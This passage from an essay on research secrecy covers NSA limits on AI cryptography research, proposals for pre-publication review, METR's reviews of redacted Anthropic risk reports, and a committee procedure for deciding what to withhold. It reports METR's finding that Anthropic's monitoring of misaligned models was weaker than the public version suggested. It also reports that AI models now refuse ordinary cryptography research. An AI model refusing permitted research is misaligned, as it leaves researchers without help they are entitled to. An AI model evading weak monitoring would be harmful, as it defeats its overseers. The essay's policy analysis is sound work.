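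Other critics object to leaving the knowledge with a few companies and officials. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, since an agency that breaks codes can benefit from a flaw that everyone else would want to fix. There is no public evidence that it did. He argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, which sets civilian standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

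Castro (2026) made a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argued that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.

The restrictions may already affect people who have never seen the secret findings. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports hearing from colleagues that leading AI models now refuse to help with ordinary research they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that such limits could stifle independent research and give the NSA far more control over the field. The reports of refusals are anecdotes, but the danger is plausible because academics depend on models that a few companies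 control. One possible remedy is tiered access, with independent cryptographers helping to decide who qualifies. It would have to include researchers outside the United States. Otherwise, according to one of the sources in Geo News, some of them could find their own work classified and lose access to it.

### Compulsory review before publication

A required "first look" for the NSA would be compulsory review limited to cryptography. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) covers a much broader form. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence until people could develop it safely.

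Pre-publication review is one of 28 possible methods in Scher's catalogue. Organisations and researchers likely to do prohibited work would have to submit their results before publication to the authorities, who would check, perhaps with automated classifiers, that the work was not banned. Scher roughly ranked 12 ways to monitor organisations that had declared themselves by how promising they were, and placed pre-publication review eighth, behind automated review of the organisations' code and permanent auditors on their premises.

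In this review, the authorities would mainly ask whether a result could make AI more capable, whereas a review for misuse would ask whether a criminal could use it. They might therefore block an efficient new training method with no obvious criminal use, and approve a detailed study of telephone fraud that revealed nothing about building better models.

Scher also proposes that researchers register their plans before starting, which is closer to the early review that Partnership on AI recommended. He expects registration to prevent mainly accidental violations, since people who intend to break the rules could avoid registering. He acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. An official who can forbid a project may therefore predict its consequences no better than colleagues who discuss it at a seminar.

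Many researchers could escape both kinds of review. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each needed less computing capacity than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every group with that much equipment. Computer scientists often share code publicly as they work, and those in high-risk areas would have to stop doing so. He warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could abuse the methods in his catalogue to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

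Scher cites two American laws as precedents for pre-publication review. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of a patent application that could endanger national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default (lawyers call it "born secret"), even if a private person works it out without access to government documents.

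Both laws cover less than a general review of AI research would, and the government has had trouble applying them to ideas that other people can discover. In 1978 it issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act for an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. The Act also applies only to people who seek a patent, and most authors of AI papers never do.

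In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and *The Progressive* then published the article.

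## Checking a decision to withhold

The US government had to justify itself to a judge when it stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article, but a company can withhold its own research without convincing anyone. It may be protecting the public, or it may be protecting a product or its reputation, or hiding a weak result. Outsiders see the same gap in the paper in each case.

Partnership on AI listed the difference between academic and industrial research norms among the problems its white paper left unsolved. Academics need to publish, but a company loses part of its lead if it tells competitors how it trained a model. A technique that would help a competitor might also help a criminal, so a company can give a true safety reason for withholding details it would have withheld anyway to protect its lead.

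According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information is kept private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's answer is to let outside evaluators read the private material and publish their conclusions. One of them, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has now seen enough private material to show how much a redaction can matter.

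### What readers of the full version found

In March 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read all five and asked four questions:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
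- Is the stated reason correct?
- Does the cut strike a fair balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
- Does the missing text affect any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had labelled four cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. Only a reviewer with the full text could have made these small corrections. METR judged that publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat and taught the public little, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

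The public could not see the text marked as redacted or Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers led METR to soften or drop a criticism. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put that information in the report.

The missing material mattered more in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

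Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the risk while trusting one safeguard, the monitoring, too much. That error would matter more with a more capable model, because the company could no longer rely on the model's limits and would need the monitoring to work.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The right is still a problem, because if a company vetoes a review, the public can't read it and may never learn that it existed.

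The terms changed that month. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the work METR published on 5 November. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

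In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the evaluators report that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could state their main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. Deeper access had given METR a better view, but it also meant that more of what METR knew was confidential.

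One detail that became public shows how a true statement can leave a false impression. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

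A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

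White at least did not present the cuts as protection against criminals, but the reason is still hard to classify. Anthropic's chief executive has called for AI companies to slow down, so the company could sincerely believe that helping its rivals is dangerous. Secrecy also protects its lead. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to the cuts, and Anthropic may not be able to either.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant's standard of independence would probably disqualify METR.

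METR's reviews in October and November included conclusions that Anthropic would not have welcomed, which counts against the charge that METR was too close to the company. The objection about authority remains, because METR could report that evidence was missing but had no power to publish that evidence or pass it to Parliament. A reader appointed and paid by somebody other than the company would be in a stronger position.

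### A committee for each restriction

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a procedure that makes decisions to withhold open to challenge. The procedure is part of a wider code for safety research and starts from four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the team releases | What outsiders still depend on |
|---|---|---|
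| L0, public | Code, tests, overall results, and data where the law allows | Nothing |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks | The team's account of what it cut |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who repeat or attack the work | Whoever does the vetting |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for waiting, then the material itself once the risk falls | Somebody noticing that the risk has fallen |

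Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and the side effects they find. The ladder has no level for material that should never be released, such as a copy of a volunteer's voice.

A team that wants to withhold something has to convene a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures. If people will rely on a claim to decide whether to deploy a system or how to govern it, the decision about withholding goes to a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to a university ethics board.

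This leaves a loophole for less important claims. All three members could work for the same company, because the safety reviewer only has to be independent of the study.

The committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger.
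4. The disclosure level.
5. A date or condition for considering wider release.

If any part is missing, the committee has grounds to refuse the restriction. If the committee approves it, it publishes a log entry with the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and a basic reason. The members sign the entry by name, which gives them a reason to be careful and lets critics know whom to ask.

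Anyone can appeal through a public channel for corrections. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

Navaie's ladder covers both trade secrets and dangerous information, but the form covers only misuse. A company that wants to keep a training method from its competitors can't complete the first part honestly unless it can name someone who might plausibly misuse the method. A separate form for commercial secrets would be better. The company would state that its reason is commercial, and the committee would check that the withheld material contains no evidence about safety.

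Navaie describes the code as a proposal and "not a validated intervention", and does not report any organisation using it. A trial with a conference, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned testing stages. If only one company adopted the code, it would bear costs that its competitors avoided, so Navaie expects adoption to depend on conferences, funders or regulators requiring it.

### One request from start to finish

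Suppose a company sells software that detects cloned voices and publishes a study to persuade banks to use it. It asks to withhold two things "for security reasons". One is a set of adjustments that made cloned voices more likely to get past the detector. The other is the detector's false-alarm rate. It rejected 8% of genuine callers.

Banks will use the study to decide whether to deploy the detector, so the request goes to a standing body that includes the lead researcher, a safety specialist from another department and a fraud investigator from outside the company.

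The form is easy to complete for the adjustments. Fraudsters who already have cloning software could use the adjustments against any bank that installs the detector. This misuse is plausible because the adjustments worked in the company's own tests. Describing them in general terms would warn banks without teaching anyone how to make them, and vetted researchers could receive the details. The body chooses L2 and sets a review for 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company fixes the weakness.

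The request to hide the false-alarm rate fails at the first part of the form because nobody can explain how knowing that the detector inconveniences honest customers would help a fraudster. A bank with a million callers a year, however, would want to know that the detector might turn away 80,000 of them. The body refuses the request, so the company has to publish the figure to comply with the code.

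The public log now has one entry, which says that the company has withheld adjustments to cloned audio because they could help callers defeat a detector in use. In July 2027 an academic notices that the review date has passed and appeals. The appeal goes to a new committee of three, at least two of whom must not have served before. The members learn that the company repaired the detector in March, and they order the release of the adjustments.

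The academic could base an appeal on the date because the date was public. Appealing against the original reasoning would have been much harder, since the log gives only a basic reason and the completed form may be too sensitive to publish. The appeal committee should therefore read the full form, even if the person appealing can't.

The procedure also depends on the company making a request. If it had left the false-alarm rate out of the paper, no committee would have met. Navaie's code requires researchers to report unfavourable results. It also proposes random checks of the material behind published papers, which might catch the omission. A bank could also ask for the rate.

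### What withholding costs other researchers

A paper that withholds details is hard to refute. If another group can't get a published defence to work, the missing details may explain the failure, or the defence may never have worked. In a small pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Many papers might therefore go unchecked even if they were published in full, but withholding details also rules out a later check, when the claim may have become important.

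One remedy is to give the complete material to an independent team and publish its verdict. Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose some of the claims for review, so that a company can't offer only its strongest work, and paying for the reviews with 5 to 10% of funders' budgets for safety research. Researchers who withhold a file can also publish its hash, a short code that is computed from the contents and changes if anybody edits them. When the file is released, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the results. If the file contains something easy to guess, such as a single percentage, the researchers have to add random text before computing the hash. Otherwise, an outsider could compute the hash for every likely value and find the match.

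Controlled access favours people who are easy to vet. A professor at a famous university can prove who they are and has a legal office to sign the agreement. An independent researcher may have an equally good reason to see the material but have neither of these advantages. Navaie would require teams to disclose any privileged access behind their results. This would let readers discount the evidence, but it wouldn't help researchers without access. Letting outsiders submit tests without receiving the material would help, but unless a third party held the material, they would have to reveal their tests to the organisation they were examining.

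Partnership on AI warned that its own recommendations could curtail scientific inquiry and openness. Researchers may avoid a harmless subject because it resembles a dangerous one, and this is hard to measure because projects that nobody starts leave no record. Narrow redactions help. If a committee withholds one table and publishes the rest, it shows that the subject is still open, whereas withholding the whole paper warns researchers away from related subjects.

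A demanding procedure can also discourage researchers from withholding details that they should withhold. A lone researcher who has found a dangerous detail can publish it without asking anyone, but under Navaie's rules would have to find two other people before leaving it out. Shared committees, run by a conference or a university for anyone who needs one, would remove most of that burden. The researcher should also be able to withhold the detail while the committee decides.

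Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad decision to withhold, but a date for review is a weaker safeguard than a date for release. Under Navaie's procedure, nothing becomes public just because the date passes. A commercial secret that bears on safety could reasonably be released automatically after, say, a year unless a committee renews the restriction. Automatic release would be reckless for material that could contribute to mass deaths, because the material would become public if the committee forgot to meet.

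People also disagree about what is dangerous. Partnership on AI listed subjectivity and cultural differences among the risks of its proposals. A system that identifies faces in a crowd may look like ordinary policing to reviewers in one country and like a tool of persecution to people in another. A committee drawn from a single laboratory may never notice that it has taken a side. Answering the form's question about who could misuse the material, and how, at least makes the committee's assumptions visible. A reviewer from a place where the harm is likely can then dispute them. That reviewer may argue for more disclosure as well as less, since people who expect to be the targets of a technology often have the most use for a description of how it works.
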